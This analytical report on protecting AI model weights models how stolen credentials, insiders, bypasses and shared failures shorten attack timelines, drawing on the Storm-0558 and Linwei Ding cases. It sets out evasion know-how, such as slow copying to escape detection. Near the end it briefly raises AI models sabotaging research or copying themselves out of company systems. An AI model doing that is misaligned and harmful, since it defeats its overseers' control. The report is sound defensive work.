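Passwords are the most familiar target. Kutscher lists the usual sources: accidentally exposed databases and source code, malware that collects saved passwords from infected machines, and criminal forums. A second factor, such as a code on the employee's phone, stops many thieves who have only the password. But one criminal group got around this by calling help desks, posing as employees, and asking staff to reset passwords and change second-factor settings.

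After an employee logs in, the server issues a session token, which the browser sends with each later request so that the employee doesn't have to log in again. Many session tokens are bearer tokens, meaning the server admits whoever presents one. A thief who copies such a token needs neither the password nor the second factor, because the employee has already supplied both.

Machine accounts belong to programs, such as a backup job or a training script. Nobody is there to answer a second-factor prompt, so the program often keeps its key in a file or in its own code. In 2025, according to Kutscher, attackers stole such keys from software suppliers and used them to enter the networks of the suppliers' customers. An account that moves large files every night would also help an attacker copy model weights unnoticed.

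A signing key is more useful to an attacker than any of these. An identity system signs each token it issues with a cryptographic key, and other systems accept any token with a valid signature. Whoever holds the key can make tokens for any user the system covers, without stealing anything from that user.

Much of this theft takes place before the attack begins, on machines that the defender doesn't monitor. Attackers can also buy credentials that others have stolen. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, describes brokers who package and sell credentials to ransomware groups. For half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, the leak came within 95 days before the attack. As with the preparation of an exploit, none of this time counts as delay.

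### A researcher's account in the invented example

Suppose the attacker in the invented five-step example has the account of a researcher who is allowed to use everything up to the research cluster but not to open the weight store. The attacker passes A, B and C without delay. The example ignores the time a real attacker would need to find their way around. Opening the weight store still takes 60 hours, copying takes 10, and the response takes 48.

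The result depends on whether anyone notices the logins. If the defender still has a 0.3 chance of detecting each login, an alarm at A, B, C or D leaves 70 hours, which is enough, and the probability of interruption stays at 0.76. If the logins look normal and the chance of detection at A to C is zero, only the sensor at D is useful, and the probability falls to 0.30.

Taking away the delay and the detection separately shows which loss matters:

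| Effect of the stolen account (invented numbers) | Remaining delay at A, B and C (h) | Detection at each of A, B and C | P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original example) | 160, 140, 110 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| Removes the delay at A to C | 70, 70, 70 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| Removes the detection at A to C | 160, 140, 110 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Removes both | 70, 70, 70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Removes the delay and lowers detection to 0.1 | 70, 70, 70 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

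The stolen account saves the attacker 90 hours, more than half the length of the original attack, but the time saved does not change the probability of interruption. That probability falls only because of the lost detection.

However, the lost delay uses up the defender's margin. If the response slowed to 72 hours, the probability of interruption would be 0.66 in the original example but zero with the stolen account. It would be zero even if the defender still had a 0.3 chance of noticing each login, because every alarm would leave at most 70 hours to respond.

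Even the 0.76 for the version in which the logins can still raise an alarm is probably too high. All three logins use the same account, so if the first looks normal, the next two probably will as well. If the defender either notices all three or misses all three, with a 0.3 chance of noticing them, the probability of interruption is 0.51.

The effect also depends on whose account the attacker steals. If it belonged to someone authorized to open the weight store, D would take no time either, and only the 10 hours of copying would remain. The lost delay alone would then reduce the probability of interruption to zero, even with perfect detection at every step.

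### The Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Investigators link the group to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report, counts 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

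The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer mail, but Microsoft had started listing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place without properly updating the software that told them apart. As a result, Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with the consumer key for business and government mailboxes, and the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. The case therefore combines a stolen credential with an exploit, because the key alone would not have let the group into the State Department's mail.

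When the review appeared, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, though it had drawn up 46 hypotheses. The leading one links the theft to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account, but Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. If the hypothesis is right, the group may have had the key for nearly two years before its first known use in this attack.

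Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after that process led to a major outage. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The earliest known access was on 15 May, but the logs usually went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier.

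A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June its security team noticed anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day it saw several alerts from a rule its analysts had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of mailbox access, from which the analysts had learned which applications normally opened mailboxes and how. The forged tokens had passed the login check, but the group's use of the mailboxes differed from this normal pattern.

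This detection was far from guaranteed. Microsoft provided the log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The activity could have been mistaken for normal use, and the rule had raised false alarms before. But the log was a good place to detect the theft, because a thief with a valid token can make a login look ordinary but still has to open the mailbox to read the mail. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, re-created the attack as far as it could without the key and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

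Microsoft at first assumed the group had used stolen passwords or infected devices. Britain's NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices because it suspected the group had stolen tokens from them. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and had cleared the credentials derived from it by 27 June. The response took at least nine days (216 hours) from the first anomaly, compared with 48 hours in the invented example. Microsoft's first reports dated a theft of Commerce Department data to 21 June, six days after the State Department noticed something wrong.

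State's alarm came while the group was already copying data, which corresponds to step E in the invented example. A late alarm still helps with email, because the defender can protect the new messages that arrive every day. It may be useless for model weights, because the attacker needs only one complete copy.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommended that cloud providers detect forged tokens earlier by recording every token they issue and checking each token they receive against that record. A token forged with a stolen key has no entry, so the provider can reject it and raise an alarm. Google already relied on such records as far as possible. Microsoft gained a similar advantage by accident after it revoked the 2016 key. Its own systems no longer used the key, so any new token signed with it had to come from the attacker.

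### How many intrusions begin with valid credentials

The 2026 editions of three annual security reports give shares for stolen credentials that range from 9 to 39 per cent, mainly because they count different things. Kutscher puts stolen credentials at 9 per cent of first entry points in the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025. Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives 13 per cent for Verizon's report, a share that excludes breaches caused by errors or by people misusing their own access, according to a chart caption reproduced by Descope, a vendor of login software. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites 39 per cent for breaches with credential abuse at any point in the attack. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) gives a figure for cloud incidents.

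| Source | Population | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Stolen credentials as the first way in | 9% |
| Underhill, on Verizon | 19,905 breaches from many contributors, November 2024 to October 2025, without errors and misuse | Credential abuse as the first way in | 13% |
| Center for Internet Security, on Verizon | Breaches in the same edition | Credential abuse at any point | 39% |
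| CrowdStrike | Cloud incidents in 2025 | Abuse of valid accounts | 35% |

The gap between 13 and 39 per cent matters for a timeline because many attackers get in some other way and use credentials later. An analyst who considers stolen accounts only at the first barrier would miss most of these cases. In the invented example, an attacker could use an exploit at A and then find a password that opens B and C.

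The share of attacks that start with stolen credentials has fallen. Mandiant put it at 16 per cent in 2024, and in Verizon's report vulnerabilities overtook credentials as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years. Help Net Security attributes the change mainly to slow patching, since the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43.

But Mandiant's 9 per cent probably undercounts the attackers who got in by logging in. The category typically covers attacks whose first sign is a login with valid credentials. Mandiant counts voice phishing (11 per cent) and email phishing (6 per cent) separately, although either can end with an attacker using an employee's password. If criminals bribe an employee for a password, Mandiant counts the case as an insider threat.

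None of these populations resembles a state operation against a weight store. They consist mostly of attacks on ordinary organisations. They also include only attacks that somebody noticed, so an attacker who logs in and behaves like the account's owner is among the least likely to appear. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intruders who prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware and stay for more than a year. The shares show that stolen accounts are a common way into networks, but an assessor can't use those shares as the probability that an attack on an AI company will begin with a stolen account.

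### How quickly attackers move on

CrowdStrike also publishes a "breakout time", the time from an attacker's first access to the first move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike reports an average of 29 minutes and a minimum of 27 seconds. In one case, data began to leave the network four minutes after the first access, according to *CrowdStrike*, an it-daily news article on the same report.

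Breakout time is a kind of measured delay that roughly corresponds to the start of step B in the invented example, which assigns that step 30 hours. The average covers only intruders who moved on, so those who gave up or got stuck don't raise it. It also covers criminals, many of whom profit from speed, while a spy may prefer to wait. An AI company with well-separated networks might get a longer delay than the average victim. But if it claims 30 hours, it should have tests showing that an attacker with an employee's account would need that long.

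Mandiant's even shorter figure of 22 seconds is the median time between one criminal group's first access to a network and a second group's access to it, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. An analyst shouldn't use 22 seconds as a barrier's delay, because neither group has to get past a barrier in that time. The figure is more relevant to the response, since a company that leaves a minor malware alert until the next day may by then have a more dangerous group in its network.

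### Which countermeasures help

**Hardware-bound credentials** keep a secret key inside a chip. To log in, the device proves that it holds the key without revealing it, so a thief has nothing to copy. Engineers can similarly bind a session token to a particular session or request. The Cyber Safety Review Board expects this to eliminate the theft and reuse of tokens. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 applies the principle to machines by requiring the AI chips that handle the weights to prove their identity to each other with keys held in hardware.

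Binding credentials to a device mainly limits whom an attacker can impersonate and from where. A password bought from a broker is no longer enough, because the attacker needs the employee's device or control over it. The 2021 intrusion at Microsoft shows how an attacker can get that control. The group had infected an engineer's laptop before Microsoft bought the company where the engineer worked. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a token and used it to log in as that employee. If the token had worked only on that laptop, the group would have had to work through the laptop, where monitoring software might have noticed it. But the group would have passed the later barriers just as quickly. A stolen signing key is even harder to contain, because its holder may be able to make a new token and bind it to their own machine.

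**Short-lived access** makes stolen credentials expire. The Board suggests replacing signing keys about once a month, and Mandiant advises companies to limit how long administrators hold their powers. Replacing keys that often would have stopped the 2016 key from working in 2023, and short-lived access also makes old passwords less valuable to brokers. It doesn't slow down an attacker who uses a fresh credential at once.

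Making access expire can restore chances of detection if the attack lasts longer than the credential. Suppose the researcher's access in the invented example expires every eight hours, and the attacker needs it throughout the 60 hours at the weight store. The attacker must renew it after 8 hours, with 62 hours of the attack left, and again after 16 hours, with 54 left. Later renewals leave less than the 48 hours needed to respond. If the defender has a 0.3 chance of noticing each renewal, the two early renewals and the sensor at D give three timely chances to detect the attack, and the probability of interruption rises from 0.30 to 0.66. If the attacker can renew the access silently, because they also have the password or the signing key, the probability stays at 0.30. The benefit depends on requiring something at each renewal that the attacker doesn't have.

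Approval by a second person can restore both delay and detection. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for critical operations on the weights, at least one of them from the group that has passed the strictest vetting. They suggest enforcing this with a cryptographic key split between several people or with software that waits for each approval. A thief with one stolen account then has to ask someone for approval and wait for an answer, and that person may question the request.

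In the invented example, suppose that opening the weight store requires approval and the approver recognises a false request half the time. The existing sensor at D still has a 0.3 chance of detecting the attacker. The chance that both miss is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so the probability of interruption rises from 0.30 to 0.65. Waiting for approval also adds delay, but the 70 hours that remain here are already enough.

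The 0.5 is the weak point in this calculation. An approver who sees twenty legitimate requests a day may approve the twenty-first without reading it, and the help-desk calls show that attackers can talk staff into granting access. If the attacker has stolen the approver's account too, the check adds neither delay nor detection. The check is also weaker if one of the two people is an accomplice who can explain the request convincingly.

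## What does a cooperating insider do to the timeline?

An insider can start an attack behind most of the barriers, because the company has already let them in. Suppose one of the custodians of the weight store in the invented five-step example agrees to copy the weights for a foreign state. Opening the store is part of the custodian's job, so the attack begins at E with 10 hours of copying left, while the response takes 48 hours. The probability of interruption is therefore zero even with perfect detection, as it is when an attacker steals the account of someone authorized to open the store.

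But measures that make a stolen account less useful, such as tying it to a device or making its access expire, do little against the custodian. The custodian has the device, can renew the access, and can explain an unusual transfer to a colleague.

### Access, authority and knowledge

Nuclear sites face the same problem with employees who handle dangerous material. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists three advantages an insider may have over an outsider: access, authority and knowledge. Access includes remote access to computers as well as entry to rooms. Authority is the power to carry out operations or give orders to other staff. Knowledge ranges from a rough idea of the site to an expert's understanding of how to get around its protection.

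An insider can be dangerous without having all three of access, authority and knowledge. A manager at headquarters may have little access to the plant but could issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends material elsewhere. The IAEA also counts contractors, vendors and even visiting inspectors as potential insiders. Passive insiders only supply information, while active ones open doors, ignore alarms or take the material themselves. The IAEA expects passive insiders, and active ones who avoid violence, to stop if they are likely to be identified.

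In a timeline, these advantages change different inputs. The table applies them one at a time to the invented example.

| What the insider contributes (invented numbers) | Input that changes | P(I) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original example) | None | 0.76 |
| Tells an outsider how to avoid the sensors at B and C | Detection at B and C falls to 0 | 0.51 |
| Tells an outsider about a holiday when the response is slow | Response time rises from 48 to 120 hours | 0.51 |
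| Works as a security analyst and closes every alert as a false alarm | Communication falls from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Attacks from a researcher's position | Attack starts at D with 70 hours left | 0.30 |
| Attacks from a custodian's position | Attack starts at E with 10 hours left | 0 |

The security analyst does as much damage as the custodian without touching the weights. All 160 hours of delay remain, but nobody responds to the alarms. An assessor who considers only the people with access to the weights would miss this analyst. The IAEA advises sites to write response procedures that assume someone involved in the response could be an adversary.

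### An attack that stops and starts

An insider has even less reason than an intruder hiding in a network to carry out the attack in one continuous sequence, because the insider can leave and come back the next day. According to the IAEA, insiders may carry out the steps in an unexpected order, with long gaps between them. They may do one thing and wait to see whether anyone reacts. They can also choose the day, such as one when maintenance has disrupted the usual routine. If someone notices one of these acts but not who did it, the insider may be hard to identify among their colleagues later.

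For these reasons, the IAEA concludes that a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant" to the analysis of an insider. It instead recommends scenarios, in which the analyst pairs a target with a particular kind of insider, lists the actions the insider would have to take, and identifies the protective measures the insider would face during each action. The analyst can still estimate the chance of detection and the speed of the response, but doesn't have to arrange the actions in a fixed sequence.

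The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt theft, in which the insider removes a significant quantity of material in a single act, from protracted theft. In a protracted theft, the insider repeatedly takes small quantities, which may be too small for the site's instruments to detect. They can carry each one out as they take it, or hide them on site and remove everything at once. The defender has to detect a protracted theft before the insider has accumulated the target quantity, so the deadline depends on how much the insider has taken and may be months away.

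Each repetition also gives the defender another chance to notice the copying. Suppose the hypothetical custodian divides the copying into ten one-hour transfers and makes one a week. An alarm during any of the first nine transfers comes at least a week before the copy is complete, which is more than enough time for a 48-hour response.

| How the custodian copies the weights (invented numbers) | Detection per transfer | Timely chances to detect | P(I) |
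|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, in 10 hours | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten weekly transfers | 0.3 | 9 | 0.96 |
| Ten weekly transfers | 0.05 | 9 | 0.37 |
| Ten weekly transfers | 0.01 | 9 | 0.09 |

A custodian who cares only about getting the weights out should copy them all at once, but one who also wants to keep their job and freedom may prefer to go slowly. If each of ten small transfers has a 1 per cent chance of detection, the chance that anyone notices is about 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single large transfer. A state that can get the custodian out of the country in time removes much of the reason for caution. Slow copying also has a drawback that nuclear thieves don't face, because all ten pieces must come from the same version of the model and the company may replace that version before the copying is finished.

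The 0.96 in the table also depends on the custodian not knowing about the alarm, because no barrier forces the custodian to wait a week between transfers. If an investigator asks about the third transfer, the custodian can copy the remaining seven pieces in seven hours. The company should therefore cut off access before it asks any questions.

### What nuclear sites rely on

The IAEA recommends both preventive measures, which reduce the number of potential insiders and their opportunities, and protective measures, which detect, delay and respond to their actions. Prevention includes background checks and limits on each person's access, authority and knowledge. The IAEA considers prevention effective but hard to quantify, so most of its benefit would not appear in a probability of interruption.

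Delay is still useful, but mainly as an aid to detection. Locks and restraints close to the material can be effective if the area is under continuous surveillance, because the insider then has to work on them while someone is watching. Sites can also divide duties among several people, so that an insider needs more tools and skills and has more chances to make a visible mistake. For computer systems, however, the IAEA notes that delays may not work against an insider who can use existing credentials to gain privileged access. It advises sites to emphasise prevention and, even more, detection and response.

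One such form of detection is the two-person rule, under which nobody works alone with the most sensitive material. Both people need a clear view of each other and the material, and enough technical knowledge to recognise an unauthorized act and report it in time. The IAEA warns that long friendship can make a pair complacent and advises managers to rotate the teams.

Sites also record the types, quantities and locations of their nuclear material and compare these records with regular physical inventories. This accounting can reveal a theft that every guard and camera missed. To hide the loss, the thief must falsify records or keep the missing amount within the measurement error.

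The analogy with model weights fails here because after the custodian copies the weights, every file is still in the store and an inventory would find nothing missing. The company can count file reads and measure how much data leaves the network, but only while the copying takes place. If it fails to record a transfer, or the custodian can alter the record, no later inventory will reveal the theft.

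Some of the IAEA's suggestions for computer systems may partly fill this gap. A site can compare its network traffic with a normal baseline, or set up false targets and watch for attempts to open them. A decoy weight file might expose a researcher looking for something to steal, but it is less likely to fool a custodian, who presumably knows which file is real. A limit on how much data can leave the store would apply to both.

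### Linwei Ding's uploads at Google

A software engineer at Google copied confidential AI files for almost a year, and the company found out only after he had stopped. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), states that Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. His job gave him access to confidential information about the chips, the software platform and the models that ran on them.

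Ding uploaded files from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors alleged that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. They first counted more than 500 files, but raised the count to more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

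Google had several measures that might have caught Ding. It logged certain data transfers, restricted sensitive files to employees who needed them for their work, and had automated tools and analysts look for suspicious activity. One check compared where an employee logged in with where that employee's badge was used. But while Ding was in China promoting his own company, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A borrowed badge could defeat such a check if the login also seemed to come from the office. The 2024 indictment charged only Ding and does not allege that the person who used his badge knew about the files.

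On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. Six days later he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first of them and almost eight months after the last.

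Google had therefore recorded the uploads without recognising them as theft. In a timeline, logging every transfer justifies a high probability of detection at that step only if a person or program can tell theft from ordinary work soon enough. At Google, the decisive clue was a conference appearance outside the company's network.

The December alarm also shows that a slow response can give an insider time to copy what he has stolen. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If he resigned on 26 December, as the indictment states, he downloaded them after the interview of 8 December. He had learned from the interview that Google was looking, while the earlier files were still in his account.

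In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

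Ding took documents using a notes application, which could not have moved terabytes of weights. But his case shows how statistics on insiders can understate the threat. After the August ruling, a count of people convicted of spying for a state would leave him out, although a state could have used what he took.

### How likely is it that an attacker can recruit someone?

Suppose N people can each open the weight store alone, and the attacker has a chance q of recruiting any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of recruiting at least one is:

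1 − (1 − q)^N

If opening the store takes two people, the attacker needs at least two recruits. The chance of that is smaller by the chance of recruiting exactly one:

1 − (1 − q)^N − Nq(1 − q)^(N−1)

| Chance of recruiting each person, q (invented) | People with access, N | At least one recruit | At least two recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
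| 0.001 | 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 87% | 60% |

If each custodian has a 99 per cent chance of refusing to help an attacker, a company with 200 custodians should still expect the attacker to find one who agrees. Cutting the number of custodians to 10 reduces the chance of that from 87 per cent to less than 10 per cent. If the company kept all 200 but required two people to act together, the attacker would still have a 60 per cent chance of finding two recruits. The two-person rule is far more effective in a small group, because a second recruit is much harder to find.

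The formula is simple, but nobody knows q. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) tries to estimate it for US weapon systems from historical cases. Bryant starts with 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information out between 1985 and 2017. He divides by a military and civilian workforce that shrank from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million, and gets a probability of about one in a million that any given person is such an insider. He then assumes that nine out of ten spies are never caught, which raises the figure to one in 100,000. At that rate, if 50 people have access to an encryption key, the chance that one of them will hand it over is 0.0005.

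The first difficulty is that Bryant treats an annual rate as the total chance that a given person is a spy. A workforce averaging 2.6 million over 33 years amounts to about 86 million person-years, so 83 cases are roughly one per million people per year. Over ten years, with his own allowance for uncaught spies, the chance of a spy in 50 positions would be about 0.005, ten times his figure.

The average also includes many people who have nothing a foreign state would pay much for. If, for illustration, all 83 cases came from the 5 per cent of the workforce with the most valuable access, the rate in that group would be 20 times the average. Bryant acknowledges assuming a uniform threat, but weight custodians have more valuable access than the average employee.

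Bryant's worst case is that nine out of ten spies were never caught, but the data set no upper limit on how many escaped detection. Uncaught spies may also have been more careful or had better help, so the known cases could mislead an analyst about how insiders work as well as how many there are.

The most serious problem is that Bryant wants the probability that an attack succeeds once an adversary has decided to attempt it in a particular way, but his historical rate is an average over millions of people, most of whom no foreign service ever tried to recruit. An OC5 operation against an AI company could study its custodians for years, choose one with debts or family abroad, and offer money or make threats. The chance of success against that person might be one in ten or one in a thousand, and 83 old cases give no way to tell which. Bryant presents his tree as a notional example and generally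 prefers ranges to single figures, but a range for recruitment would be very wide. With 200 people, his rate of one in 100,000 gives a 0.2 per cent chance of at least one success, while a rate of one in a hundred gives 87 per cent.

The formula also assumes that recruits act independently, which is unlikely in practice. One insider may persuade a friend to join, or deceive an honest colleague. In the row with 50 people and a q of 0.01, the two-person rule lowers the attacker's chance from 39 to 9 per cent. But if a single recruit can fool an honest partner half the time, the chance is 24 per cent.

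Rotating the pairs makes it harder for two friends to work together every day, but two recruits can wait until they are paired. If a company draws each pair at random from ten custodians, any given two will work together in one operation out of 45 on average. After 100 operations, the chance that they have been paired at least once is 89 per cent.

The formula also omits the risk attackers take with each person they approach. Suppose each approach has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a person who refuses has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If a single report ends the campaign, the attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of recruiting someone first, however many people have access. Encouraging employees to report may therefore protect the weights more than adding another lock. The IAEA advises managers to make employees feel responsible for reporting suspicious behaviour and to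 assure them that they won't be disciplined for it.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft standard for SL5 combines approval by two people with strict rules about who may enter. In the invented example, approval at the weight store gave the defender another chance to raise an alarm while 70 hours remained. A custodian has only 10 hours of copying left, so an extra alarm is worthless and the second person must be able to block the copying. If the approver recognises a false request half the time and a refusal stops the transfer at once, the probability of interruption rises from zero to 0.5. A refusal must also freeze the request, because if the custodian could ask two more colleagues, the chance that all three refuse would be only 0.125.

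Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar principle to buildings. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the protected areas where systems can reach the weights. Only staff at the highest of five vetting levels may enter unescorted, and they must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and staff at the fourth level.

Screening at all five levels starts with a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitors staff more closely as their access grows. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth must give notice of travel. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they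 leave the company.

Several of these rules cover things Ding concealed. His employment agreement with Google already restricted outside work related to the company's business, but he never told Google about either Chinese company. When an employee breaks a disclosure rule, the rule helps only if the company has some independent way to find out.

Vetting staff is harder for a company than for a government, because a company can use only the sources that private organisations may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme, and acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited. Their draft does not settle whether this is enough against an OC5 attacker, or whether companies will need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

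Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval particularly important because of these limits, and the recruitment formula supports this view. When q is small, halving it through better vetting halves the chance of finding one recruit but cuts the chance of finding two by about three quarters. Vetting is therefore more valuable when the company also requires two people's approval.

The draft also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of a company's systems as a distinct insider threat, but leaves specific measures for later versions. An AI agent with access to the weights could start as far along the timeline as a human custodian, and the company couldn't screen it as it would an employee, by interviewing references or checking for debts. If the company used two copies of the same model as the two approvers, a flaw or trick that misled one would probably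 mislead the other.

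## Do barrier delays still add up when any of them may be zero?

The delays along a given path still add up. If an attacker needs 20 hours at one barrier, none at the next and 60 at the one after, getting through all three takes 80 hours, whatever the reason for the zero. The sum goes wrong when an analyst uses typical delays, which assume that the attacker has to work through every barrier in the ordinary way. A capable attacker may choose a path because an exploit, a stolen account or an accomplice removes one of its delays.

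### A barrier that is either shut or open

The simplest way to include this possibility is to give each barrier two delays instead of one. With probability q, the bypass probability, the attacker gets past in no time. Otherwise the barrier costs the full T hours. The average delay is then:

average delay = (1 − q) × T

If a barrier takes 100 hours to get through and has a q of 0.1, nine in ten attackers spend 100 hours there and one in ten spends none. With the 48-hour response from the five-step example, the response to an alarm at this barrier comes too late one time in ten. The average delay is still 90 hours, so an analyst who compares only the average with the response time would consider the barrier safe.

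Sandia's formula assumes that a delay varies along a bell curve. The delay at this barrier has a standard deviation of 30 hours, and with a fixed response time of 48 hours the formula gives a 0.92 chance that the response arrives in time, close to the true 0.90. The formula gives 0.98 for a 20-hour response and 0.64 for an 80-hour one. The true chance is 0.90 in all three cases, because any response under 100 hours arrives in time if the barrier holds and too late if it fails. A company that relied on the formula might pay for a faster response and gain nothing at this barrier.

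Averages are just as reassuring for a whole path. If each of the barriers A to D in the invented example has a 0.1 chance (q) of adding no delay, independently of the others, the average length of the attack falls from 160 hours to 145, and the average probability of interruption only from 0.76 to 0.75. If q is 0.5 at each barrier, the average probability of interruption is still 0.56.

These averages apply to attackers who have a random set of bypasses and take the same path whichever ones they have. But an attacker can compare routes first. If five separate routes lead to the weights, each with its own 100-hour barrier and a q of 0.1, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one open.

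An attacker without a bypass can also wait. Suppose 100 groups want the weights and ten of them have a bypass. If all ten attack, but only ten of the other 90 think an attack is worth trying, half of the attacks meet no delay at the barrier. An analyst therefore needs to know the share of attacks that involve a bypass, which may be much larger than the share of attackers who have one.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory already split attacks on industrial control systems into fast and slow cases in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005). In their model, an attacker who has a suitable exploit ready takes one working day on average. An attacker who knows of a flaw but has no exploit for it needs 5.8 days for each flaw they try. If those attempts fail, they have to wait for a new flaw. The model weights the three times by their probabilities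 and adds them up.

In a case study, the team calculated that an expert would need 2.9 days to break into the system's weakest component, which had 19 known flaws. Under the model's formula, the expert has an exploit ready in about 60 per cent of attacks. Those attacks take one day and the rest take nearly six, which averages to 2.9 days. A defender who needs two days to respond would therefore be too slow in most attacks.

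In the model, the expert needs an average of 21 days for a component with no known flaws. The expert spends about 15 of those days waiting for a new flaw and the other six writing an exploit for it. An attacker can do both in advance, so most of the 21 days would not count as delay.

McQueen and colleagues also considered a cruder model, in which a determined attacker will get in through any known flaw. They rejected it as too pessimistic because it ignores differences between attackers. But they thought it had some merit when the attacker is highly skilled and determined to attack one particular site, which fairly describes a state that wants a frontier model's weights.

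### When one event opens several barriers

If eight barriers fail independently, each with a probability q of 0.1 of causing no delay, the probability that all eight cause no delay is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. A 1 per cent chance of a single event that opens all eight raises that probability to about 1 per cent, a million times higher. Adding eight more barriers exposed to the same event would still leave it at about 1 per cent.

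In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several barriers at once. In a network, the cause might be a flaw in an operating system that many machines run, an identity system that every other system trusts, an administrator who manages them all, or a supplier whose software updates reach every layer. An analyst who lists the barriers one by one can easily miss such a cause because it doesn't belong to any one barrier.

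In the invented example, the result depends on which barriers share a cause. The sensors still work, and the response time stays the same.

| Common cause (invented) | Barriers that lose their delay | Whole attack (h) | P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 160 | 0.76 |
| Remote-access software used at both A and B | A and B | 110 | 0.76 |
| Computing platform shared by C and D | C and D | 60 | 0.30 |
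| Identity system that B, C and D all trust | B, C and D | 30 | 0 |

If the shared platform has a flaw, only an alarm at A leaves enough time, because 60 hours remain there and 40 at B. Losing C alone would not change the probability of interruption, losing D alone would lower it by ten points, and losing both would lower it by 46. An assessor who removes one barrier at a time would therefore miss how much the probability depends on the platform.

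Sharing the platform also makes the worst case more common. Suppose C and D each vanish in 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, both vanish in 1 per cent of attacks, but if every failure comes from the platform, both vanish in 10 per cent. The average probability of interruption is similar in the two cases, at 0.75 and 0.71, but attacks that the company has only a 0.30 chance of interrupting are ten times as common when every failure comes from the platform.

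### Lohn's two strategies: blockade and delay

In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) calculated how many barriers a defender needs under two strategies. Under "blockade", the defender hopes that at least one barrier will hold against each attacker. Under "delay", the defender expects every barrier to fall eventually and tries to find and expel the attacker first. An adversary timeline applies to the second strategy, but the first shows the effect of independence between barriers more clearly.

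If each of n barriers fails with probability p, independently of the others, one attacker gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attackers succeeds is:

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With a p of 0.1, four barriers keep the chance of a breach by any of 100 attackers at about 1 per cent. Six barriers do the same against 10,000 attackers. Lohn is optimistic partly because the number of barriers a defender needs grows much more slowly than the number of attackers.

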